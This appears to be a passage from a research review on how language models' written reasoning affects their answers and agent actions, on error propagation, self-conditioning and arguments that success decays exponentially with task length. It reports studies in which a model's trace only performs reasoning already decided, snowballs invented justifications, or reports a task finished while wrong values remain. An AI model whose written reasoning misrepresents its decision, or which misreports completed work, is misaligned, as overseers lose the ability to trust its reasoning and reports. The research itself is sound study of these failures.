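Inserting activations changed the answer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers inserted the same activations in a random place. Editing the text changed 88.2% of answers, and the researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. However, their own method may understate it. Using the same technique to alter the original fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers, so the technique probably accounts for some of the difference between 76.9% and 88.2%.

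### When the model settles on an answer

Reasoning models write much longer traces than the four-sentence chains of 2023, and may reach their answer long before the end. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They took the trace up to many different points and tried to predict the final answer from each in three ways:

- They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations.
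- They made the model choose an answer immediately.
- They asked a second language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

If the first two methods succeed much earlier than the third, the model could answer before its text showed it. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

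On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe at first predicted an answer that was correct for Python 2. Late in the trace, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three smaller reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their traces. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. On average it came near the middle of the trace, even though they had left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

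Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers at random in one model's traces for difficult maths problems. With a fifth of the numbers changed, the model's answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, it stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The comparison is not quite even, because when they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, which left the model no later text in which to correct the errors. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still changed the answer in 28% of runs, although Scalena and colleagues describe that text as having little or no influence.

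Forcing an answer can also make a decision look more final than it is. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) removed the last quarter of each trace and had the model rewrite it. Across five models and four benchmarks, the model reached the same answer again in 45% to 96% of cases when the original answer was correct, and in 14% to 62% when it was wrong. The gap exists partly because there are many wrong answers and only one right one, so a faulty trace can easily move from one error to another. Even so, when a trace ended in a wrong answer, that answer was often not yet settled three quarters of the way through.

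### Easy and hard problems

If models write out reasoning to do what they cannot do in one pass, they should depend on it most when a problem is hard for them. Boppana and colleagues found this pattern. On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mainly test recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers well from the beginning, and the model reading the trace matched it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the two improved together. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier set and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so a good deal of its text was performative even on hard questions.

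Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. With smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe was less accurate at the start of the trace on the same exam questions. In most of their tests, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning.

However, Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary varied more between model families than with question difficulty. One of Google's Gemma models often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They had removed the questions that were easiest for each model, which may have hidden some of the effect of difficulty.

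A weak model may also fail to use its own text properly. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, Qwen3-4B depended on its written results about as much with six facts as with two. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of written results that determined the answer fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six. The researchers tested only runs with correct answers, so the smaller model often reached the right answer in some way other than the one it wrote down.

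### What moves an agent's actions

The effect of written reasoning is harder to isolate in agents, because a model can also pick up what to do from examples in its prompt. ReAct's gains in ALFWorld, a household game, seemed to show that thoughts improve actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* by changing the two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

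| Model | Original ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

The placebo thoughts contained nothing about the task. Verma and colleagues conclude that the gains came from the similarity between the examples and the task, and that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions mattered much. The last column strongly supports the claim about similarity. The evidence about content is mixed. Placebo thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, helped GPT-4, and reduced Claude Opus's successes by almost half. The experiment also changed the thoughts in the examples, not the ones the agents wrote during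 their own runs.

In newer systems, removing the thoughts has a moderate effect. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an agent system that solved 57.5% of a set of abstract puzzles within two attempts, and 51.75% without its tool for writing down thoughts. A single call with chain-of-thought prompting solved 30%, so most of the system's advantage over a single call came from dividing up the work and checking answers by running code.

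Thinking before acting can also make an agent perform worse. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) describes tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 moved and acted in physical surroundings. Thinking first helped with complex reasoning and long-term planning but lowered success on precise actions such as alignment and navigation.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows individual decisions from thought to action, which none of these comparisons does. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid, collect a key and pass through a locked door. At many points in each reasoning trace, the researchers made it choose one of four directions. Its preference changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the trace. When the trace stated a choice explicitly, the preference had almost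 always settled already, typically about 500 tokens before the statement.

The written reasoning seems to influence the action, not just report it. When Okcu and colleagues combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model mostly followed the reasoning. It gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that belonged with the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that belonged with the map.

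They also added a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the preferred action in every case where the model's probability for its eventual action was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed it in about 10% of cases. The text therefore influenced a decision the model had partly made, but had less influence when the model's preference was stronger. The added sentence was unusually blunt, so an ordinary sentence in a trace may have less influence.

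A thought can also matter for one step and become unnecessary later. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used software that deleted up to 80% of the reasoning paragraphs after each step but kept the actions and their results. Over 260 tasks, the agent's average score went from 0.699 to 0.718. The software deleted the paragraphs that another model could predict most easily, so it probably kept the most informative ones.

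In a separate test, deleting the agent's latest reasoning lowered its score, but clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code did not lower it. By then the code contained the conclusion, whether right or wrong.

### Harmless errors and invisible ones

Some errors in a trace therefore do no damage. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that gave the right final answer after researchers had corrupted their traces. The models, especially larger ones, also did this when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace. Without the question, they could not have ignored the trace and solved the problem again, so they must have used the trace and recovered from its errors.

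Other errors affect the action without appearing in the written reasoning. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate phones. For each step, they compared the correct action with the one the agent took and the one its thought implied. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, a correct thought followed by a wrong action was more common than a wrong thought followed by a correct action. Even with the largest models, of 72 billion parameters, a wrong action followed a correct thought in more than 10% of steps. The true figure may be lower, because the model that worked out what each thought implied was also shown the screen and may have inferred the correct action from that instead.

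Okcu and colleagues give three examples from their grid in which the model chose to move in a direction where a wall blocked the way, even though it correctly reported this when they asked it separately.

Written reasoning can narrow the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether a task needs a tool with whether they call one. A version of Qwen3-235B that does not reason first made the right judgement but took the wrong action more often than it made the wrong judgement but took the right action, by 42.58 percentage points. For the reasoning version the difference was 1.96 points, although the two versions also differ in their training.

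*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) warns that even one mismatch between thought and action can make a run fail, and recommends checking explicitly that the two agree. Such a check could catch a phone agent that pressed the wrong button. It would probably miss the invoice agent's choice to ignore tax, because the thought never mentioned tax and so seems to agree with the action.

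## How one wrong step makes later steps wrong

In the earlier example, a school shop has 3 boxes of 24 pens, sells 15 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. The table shows two possible outcomes if a model gets the multiplication wrong but does everything after it correctly.

| Chain | Pens in the boxes | After the sale | Pens per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 × 24 = 72 | 72 − 15 = 57 | 57 ÷ 3 = 19 |
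| Product written as 62 | 3 × 24 = 62 | 62 − 15 = 47 | 47 ÷ 3 = 15.67 |
| Product written as 75 | 3 × 24 = 75 | 75 − 15 = 60 | 60 ÷ 3 = 20 |

Each faulty chain contains one mistake. The subtraction and division are correct for the numbers the model wrote, but they carry the mistake into the answer, an effect called error propagation.

Both mistakes are silent errors, meaning that nothing marks them as wrong when the model makes them. The chain with 62 ends with each class receiving 15.67 pens, an impossible result that could lead the model to recheck its earlier steps. The chain with 75 ends in a whole number of pens, so it looks normal. This happens whenever the wrong product is a multiple of 3, as one in three whole numbers is.

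Error accumulation means that separate mistakes add up as a task gets longer. If a model solves 30 unrelated problems and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, even though no wrong answer causes another. Long tasks can involve both this and errors that make later steps wrong. Correcting one of the 30 unrelated answers doesn't fix any others, but in the pen example, changing 75 to 72 and redoing two lines corrects the whole chain.

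*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, also treats the accumulation of unchecked claims and the reuse of errors as separate hypotheses. It points out that a longer trace gives a model more chances to correct mistakes as well as to make them. Counting only new errors therefore cannot show that longer reasoning does harm.

### Reusing a wrong value

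A false fact can spread in the same way as the wrong number that the model reuses in the pen chains. In an example from *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), a model works out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. The telescope was launched in 1990, so the result is two years too low.

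The subtraction follows correctly from the stated year, so a check of whether each step follows from the one before would pass it. Only a check of the facts could catch the error. Chen and colleagues built a tool that does both checks, using web searches for factual claims and a logic program for the links between steps.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, measured how readily small models repeat a false statement in their context. They hid falsehoods, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among up to 30 true statements, then asked the models about the falsehoods. They compared models that use attention, the mechanism by which transformers draw on earlier tokens, with Mamba models, which combine information from the context differently.

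In the longer texts, every attention model with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 94.6% of the time. These models usually did so even when they had given the right answer without the text. Mamba models of similar size, trained on the same data, repeated it 29% to 76% of the time. The high rates are partly due to examples in the prompt that told the models to answer only from the text. The gap between the two designs still suggests that how a network processes its context affects how often it repeats a falsehood found there.

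Wrong answers from earlier in a conversation have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes tests in which such answers, attributed either to the user or to the model itself, lowered performance by 10% to 62%. The models often repeated the wrong answers and became more confident after seeing them. The effect grew with the number of wrong answers. It also occurred when the researchers chose those answers at random, so a model can adopt a wrong answer it did not already favour.

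This pattern can occur without anyone planting an error. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) traces wrong final answers back through the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. When the model reasoned more, the wrong answer tended to appear earlier in the trace and recur more often, frequently with invented details supporting it.

### Justifying an earlier answer

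Those invented details are new errors that support an old one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, named this process hallucination snowballing, a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds:

- whether a number is prime
- whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college
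- whether a list of flights connects two cities

The models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained afterwards. Merrill and Sabharwal's results suggest that a transformer cannot reliably answer hard questions about primes or flight connections in one pass, so the first word was often wrong. The models then had to fit their explanation to that answer. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave 13 and 745 as factors, although their product is 9685.

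Zhang and colleagues then started a new conversation with each model and asked about its false claims, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT identified 67% as false and GPT-4 87%. Most of these claims therefore did not come from a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models write them because training favours text that is consistent with what came before.

ChatGPT answered only 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%, but these figures are weak evidence of the models' general ability, partly because all the numbers in the test were prime. A model that tended to answer "No" would fail almost every time.

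Asking the models to think step by step kept them from answering too hastily and removed most of the errors. They answered every senator question correctly, and their error rates were at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But the reasoning can contain early errors of its own, and about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed claim. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, then used the third in its next step.

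Later experiments give some reason to doubt that the model could have told the truth all along. Sadi and colleagues took 111 wrong answers to questions about obscure facts, replaced the first wrong fact in each and had the model continue. When the replacement was correct, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. A different wrong fact reduced further errors by about as much. When they asked for the first fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right.

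These results do not contradict the 2023 results. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could identify the later claims as false, while Sadi and colleagues tested whether models had learned the fact they first got wrong. A model can lack the first fact and still generate later claims that it would identify as false in a separate conversation.

Sometimes the model has the right answer available at the start but still gives a wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines 18 models that gave short factual answers. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from versions trained to follow instructions, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model began to answer. This share rose with model size. The probability was sometimes split among several wordings of the right answer, so a wrong word could be more likely than any one of them.

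### Self-conditioning

A model's past errors can also make it more likely to make new errors that do not reuse or defend the old ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) named this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They studied how long a model could carry out a simple plan when it did not have to make the plan or know anything in advance.

#### The running-total task

They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, they supplied one or more words, and the model had to look up the values and add them to a running total:

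new total = previous total + values of this turn's words

In one example, the first turn's words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), so the total is 57. The next turn's words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary that lists their values serves as the knowledge.

Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of turns on which the model changed its previous total by the right amount. If a model wrote 60 instead of 57 on the first turn and then had to subtract 96, −36 would count as correct on the second. Reusing a wrong total therefore does not by itself lower turn accuracy.

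In the first experiment, the researchers gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant turn accuracy of 99% would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

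In separate tests, the models looked up words and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns, so neither operation was the problem by itself. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could keep a written counter that rose by one at each step, but did worse at keeping a running total. The paper attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the running total requires every turn. Performance on the counter also got worse when the researchers inserted blocks of other text into the context.

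#### Planting errors in the history

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the longer context or the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both causes mattered. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length. As the researchers added more errors to a history of the same length, accuracy fell further.

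Larger models lost less accuracy over long tasks, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when all earlier turns were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in those turns rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt also leads it to continue a pattern of mistakes.

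#### What stopped it

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. The other possible cause is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which lets the model consider each turn afresh. The traces did not refer back to earlier answers. All the earlier words were still in the context, so a model could have recalculated the total from the beginning.

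The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it did not include a trained reasoning model that kept its old traces. Some agent harnesses keep earlier reasoning in the context, and agents running in them may not benefit if the fix depends on deleting that reasoning.

The researchers also tried several remedies on other models:

- **Removing history.** When Gemma3-12B could see only the most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and a smaller window worked better. This is possible here because each new total depends only on the last one. An agent that forgot its early steps might also lose information it needed.
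- **Self-checking.** Asking models to check and recalculate the total at every turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- **Chain-of-thought prompting.** Gemma3 models with written reasoning in their history still self-conditioned. This test is hard to run fairly. If only the answers are altered, they contradict the reasoning beside them, and if the reasoning is altered too, the result may depend on what kind of mistake the researchers chose.
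- **Voting.** Taking the most common of several answers on each turn brought only a small gain.

#### Realistic tasks and the limits of the experiment

Sinha and colleagues checked whether agents do this in practice by reading failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for assistants that use tools. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

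This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the controlled experiment. People can disagree about whether a step in such a run is correct, and an agent may repeat an action because it failed to generate a better one rather than because its earlier errors are in the context. Nobody replayed these runs with the errors removed.

The running-total task also leaves out much of what agents do. It has one correct plan and few possible actions, and correcting a mistake does not raise task accuracy. Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also stress that they observed self-conditioning in current models and that further training might change it.

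A separate test measured how many values a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could add more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them. The test does not measure resistance to self-conditioning, because the model gives only one answer and has no earlier answers to imitate.

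### Histories unlike those seen in training

Another reason errors spread is that a model may have had little practice in continuing from a mistake. In basic training, a language model learns to predict each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. When it runs, the earlier tokens are its own:

- in training: p(yₜ | x, y₁\*, …, yₜ₋₁\*)
- in use: p(yₜ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁)

Here y\* stands for the tokens of the training text and ŷ for tokens the model has generated. Researchers call the mismatch exposure bias. In the pen example, worked solutions in the training data will almost always follow "3 × 24 =" with 72. The model therefore sees few texts that continue from 75, and even fewer in which the writer notices the mistake and starts again. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, bounds the worst-case damage that this kind of mismatch can do.

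Exposure bias and self-conditioning are hard to tell apart in an experiment. A history full of wrong totals is unlike most training text and also gives the model a pattern of errors to continue, so Sinha and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

One remedy is to train the model on its own output. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed doing this with reinforcement learning, so that the model would encounter its own mistakes during training and learn to respond to them. This would also fit the results for Qwen3's thinking mode. Zhang and colleagues instead suggested training on examples that contain a wrong solution, a statement that it is wrong, and then a correct solution.

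### Early errors, late errors and recovery

Reasoning models recover from many planted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 1,157 maths, science and logic problems that all the models had solved. They interrupted each model's own correct trace after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one change and had the model continue from there eight separate times.

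They tried seven changes:

- a wrong reasoning step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain of reasoning on an unrelated topic
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far

In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Larger models generally recovered more often, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

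Changes near the beginning of the trace did more damage than later ones, probably because a late change leaves more of the correct work intact. By then the model has often also settled on an answer, as Scalena and colleagues found.

Models often began to recover by expressing doubt. After reading the invented fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt. This rate jumped after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

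The paraphrase had the opposite effect. It kept the meaning of the reasoning but removed many of the hesitant phrases, and the model continued in the same confident style, with only about 8% of the following sentences expressing doubt. Of the seven changes, the paraphrase lowered accuracy most consistently, although it contained no error.

It is less clear that doubt itself causes recovery. Traces that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than those that did not. Von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change they made to the reasoning in the logic problems. This raised success by less than one percentage point when the change was a wrong step, and by up to 20 points when it was the opening of an unrelated chain. The gain for wrong steps may be small partly because models already recovered from them often.

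Recovery also lengthens the trace. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step added 9% to 32% to the trace's length, and a Wikipedia paragraph added at least 53%. The ninth model wrote about five times as much after almost any change, including a harmless one.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model's first step affects its final answer on competition maths problems. The researchers defined the first step as everything before the model wrote "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average.

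This is only a correlation. A first step counted as incorrect if the model answered wrongly when made to stop there, so some of these steps may have been unfinished rather than mistaken. Models also make more wrong first steps on harder problems, although even among the easiest problems, accuracy was 33% lower when the first step was wrong.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues planted the error themselves. They took a correct solution, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10. They inserted this altered solution as the model's first step, followed by the word "Alternatively". The table shows how often two models then gave the right final answer.

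| Model | Correct solution as first step | Altered solution as first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The comparison exaggerates the harm, because the correct version gave the model almost the whole solution. Liao and colleagues' third experiment has a fairer baseline. It tested models on 53 hard problems, with and without a faulty first step written by a smaller model. These faulty steps averaged 1,355 tokens. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points for seven of the eight models. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected and solved 47.2% of the problems.

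The two papers reached different conclusions largely because their experiments differed. Von Recum and colleagues mostly planted one bad step in sound reasoning about a problem the model could solve. Liao and colleagues planted a long, coherent attempt at a problem that was often beyond the model, and they chose attempts from which two other models had failed to recover. Such an attempt may be consistent throughout, unlike sound reasoning with one false step inserted.

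Models may also recover from their own errors less easily in some subjects than in others. When Iwase and colleagues had models rewrite the ends of their traces, wrong answers recurred about 25% to 60% of the time in maths and 15% to 40% in science. They suggest, but did not test, that a miscalculation can be consistent with every step after it, while gaps in scientific knowledge lead to more varied guesses.

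A model is therefore most likely to recover when it can solve the problem and the error contradicts something else in its context. The model that writes 75 can reread "3 boxes of 24" and multiply again. Nothing in the invoice agent's context indicated that invoice 211 was missing.

### Errors that outlast the text

An agent's mistake can also change a file, a database or someone's inbox. Correcting or deleting the text in the agent's history does not undo that change. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent's history does not match the outside world.

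In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up each entry with tools. The researchers saved 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then restored each run and had another model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over. The wrong value was in the grid every time, and only the history varied. The table shows how many of the next few entries that needed filling or correcting were right at the end.

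| History that the new model received | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake visible | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Altered to show the agent entering the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, but one helped and the other did harm. The altered history made the entry look as if it needed no further work. But most of the harm was to other entries, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

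Most of the gain from the truthful note came from the entry it named. The note also supplied the correct value, which a real system might not have. In a further test, a note that identified the mistake without giving the correct value had no clear effect. The note came as a user message, which may have given it extra weight.

The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed an app's data, for instance by sending an email. They varied whether the change was actually present in the app and whether the message in the agent's history reported success or failure. A model then took over, and the figures show how often it completed the whole task.

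| State of the app | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

A false message in the history lowered success both when it reported a change that was missing and when it reported a failure after the change had been made. The model could carry on without the missing change in the first case, and might repeat the action in the second. In tasks where the change had added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

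Pakhomov and colleagues tested six more models, and six of the eight tested in total clearly showed the same overall pattern. But some of the effect may come from the wording of the two messages rather than their truth, because the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was only the app's usual confirmation.

The researchers created the false messages in AppWorld because all the changes reported as successful in the original runs had really taken place. In the grid task, the mismatch arose without their intervention. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid still held a wrong value. A tool had confirmed that it stored this value, but had not checked whether the value was right.

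## Must success fall exponentially with length?

Some errors spread, some do no harm, and models repair others. A well-known argument ignores these differences and concludes that a language model must fail if its output is long enough. It comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument on one slide. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

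P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The slide concluded that models which write one token after another "are doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

For an agent, a step takes the place of a token. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The calculation rests on four premises:

- The chance of an error is the same at every step.
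- Errors are independent of each other.
- Nothing later repairs an error.
- A single wrong step is enough to make the whole task fail.

The premise of independence is stronger than the argument needs. Whatever the links between steps, the chance of a flawless run is

P(no errors in n steps) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where qᵢ is the chance that step i is right when all the steps before it were right. If none of these factors ever rises above 1 − e, the product cannot exceed (1 − e)ⁿ. Success must therefore fall at least exponentially if every step, however well the run has gone so far, carries at least some fixed chance of an error that ruins the task for good. Whether language model agents meet that condition is a question about the agents, and algebra cannot settle it.

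### From step accuracy to horizon length

The formula also gives the horizon length, which is the task length at which the success rate falls to a stated level s. If each step succeeds with probability p = 1 − e, then

pⁿ = s
n × ln p = ln s
n = ln s / ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result, in steps, for four levels of step accuracy.

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 90% success |
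|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 1,054 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. Requiring higher reliability makes it much shorter. An agent that completes half of its 69-step tasks can handle tasks of only about ten steps if it must succeed 90% of the time.

LeCun draws a pessimistic conclusion from the formula, but Sinha and colleagues, who derive the horizon length under the same simplifying assumptions, draw an optimistic one. A 50% horizon of 64 steps needs a step accuracy of 98.92%. Doubling the horizon to 128 steps needs 99.46%, and doubling it again to 256 needs 99.73%. Each doubling needs half the accuracy gain of the one before, so progress that looks slow on short tests can mean rapid growth in the length of task a model can finish.

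GPT-5 handled 2,176 numbers in one turn on the running-total task, which would require a step accuracy of about 99.99% if the premises held. Testing the formula requires success rates at several lengths, because some value of e will fit any single success rate.

### The constant error rate

A language model does not find all tokens equally hard. In the invoice example, once the model has written "Harbour", the word "Café" is almost certain, while the choice between Maria Lopez and Maria Chen is open. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this difference into the formula. They call a token "key" if getting it right depends on distant context or on general knowledge. Examples are factual claims, logical connectives and references back to something mentioned earlier. The remaining tokens follow from grammar, common phrases and the surrounding text. With k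 key tokens among n,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the others. Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as context builds up, which leaves mainly the first factor. Success then depends on how fast the number of key tokens grows with the text's length, n. They hypothesise that it grows more slowly than n and describe three possible patterns: it grows with the logarithm of n, grows with a fractional power of n such as the square root, or stops growing at a maximum.

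The table works out these cases using invented numbers, with e_key at 1% and e_non at zero. The first row adds the case where key tokens stay a fixed share of the text.

| Number of key tokens | Key tokens in 1,000 | Success | Key tokens in 100,000 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 90 | 40% | 9,000 | practically 0% |
| √n | 32 | 72% | 316 | 4% |
| 10 × ln n | 69 | 50% | 115 | 31% |
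| Never more than 50 | 50 | 61% | 50 | 61% |

The argument against exponential decay works only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, and there is little evidence that it does. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, which supports the claim that key tokens are few. But they also describe this share as stable, so k grows in proportion to n. Success then still falls exponentially, though about 11 times more slowly than if every token were key.

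To support the idea of a maximum, Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a method that compresses a model's context by 99% and lowers accuracy by less than 1.5%. This measures how much of a text a model has to keep to use it, not how many decisions it has to get right while writing. They present their model as a synthesis of other people's results and call its predicted patterns "arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves". Nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

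The model is most convincing for a long text about one decision, but an agent's steps are often decisions. To send Maria one invoice, the agent had to choose which Maria to send it to, what "latest" meant and how to treat tax. An agent that sends invoices to 100 customers may have to make 300 such choices, so its k grows with the length of the job.

The error rate can also rise. Sinha and colleagues saw accuracy fall over a long run even when the history was free of errors. The later factors in the product above are then smaller than the early ones, so the chance of a flawless run falls faster than exponentially. Self-conditioning doesn't cause that decline, because a flawless run contains no errors for the model to imitate.

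### Independent errors

LeCun has acknowledged that the second premise, independence, is weak, calling it "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman then asks whether the training data, which presumably contain more truth than falsehood, might lead a model back to correct answers. LeCun replies that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, but that there are far too many other possible prompts to cover, and he expects the model to answer those with nonsense.

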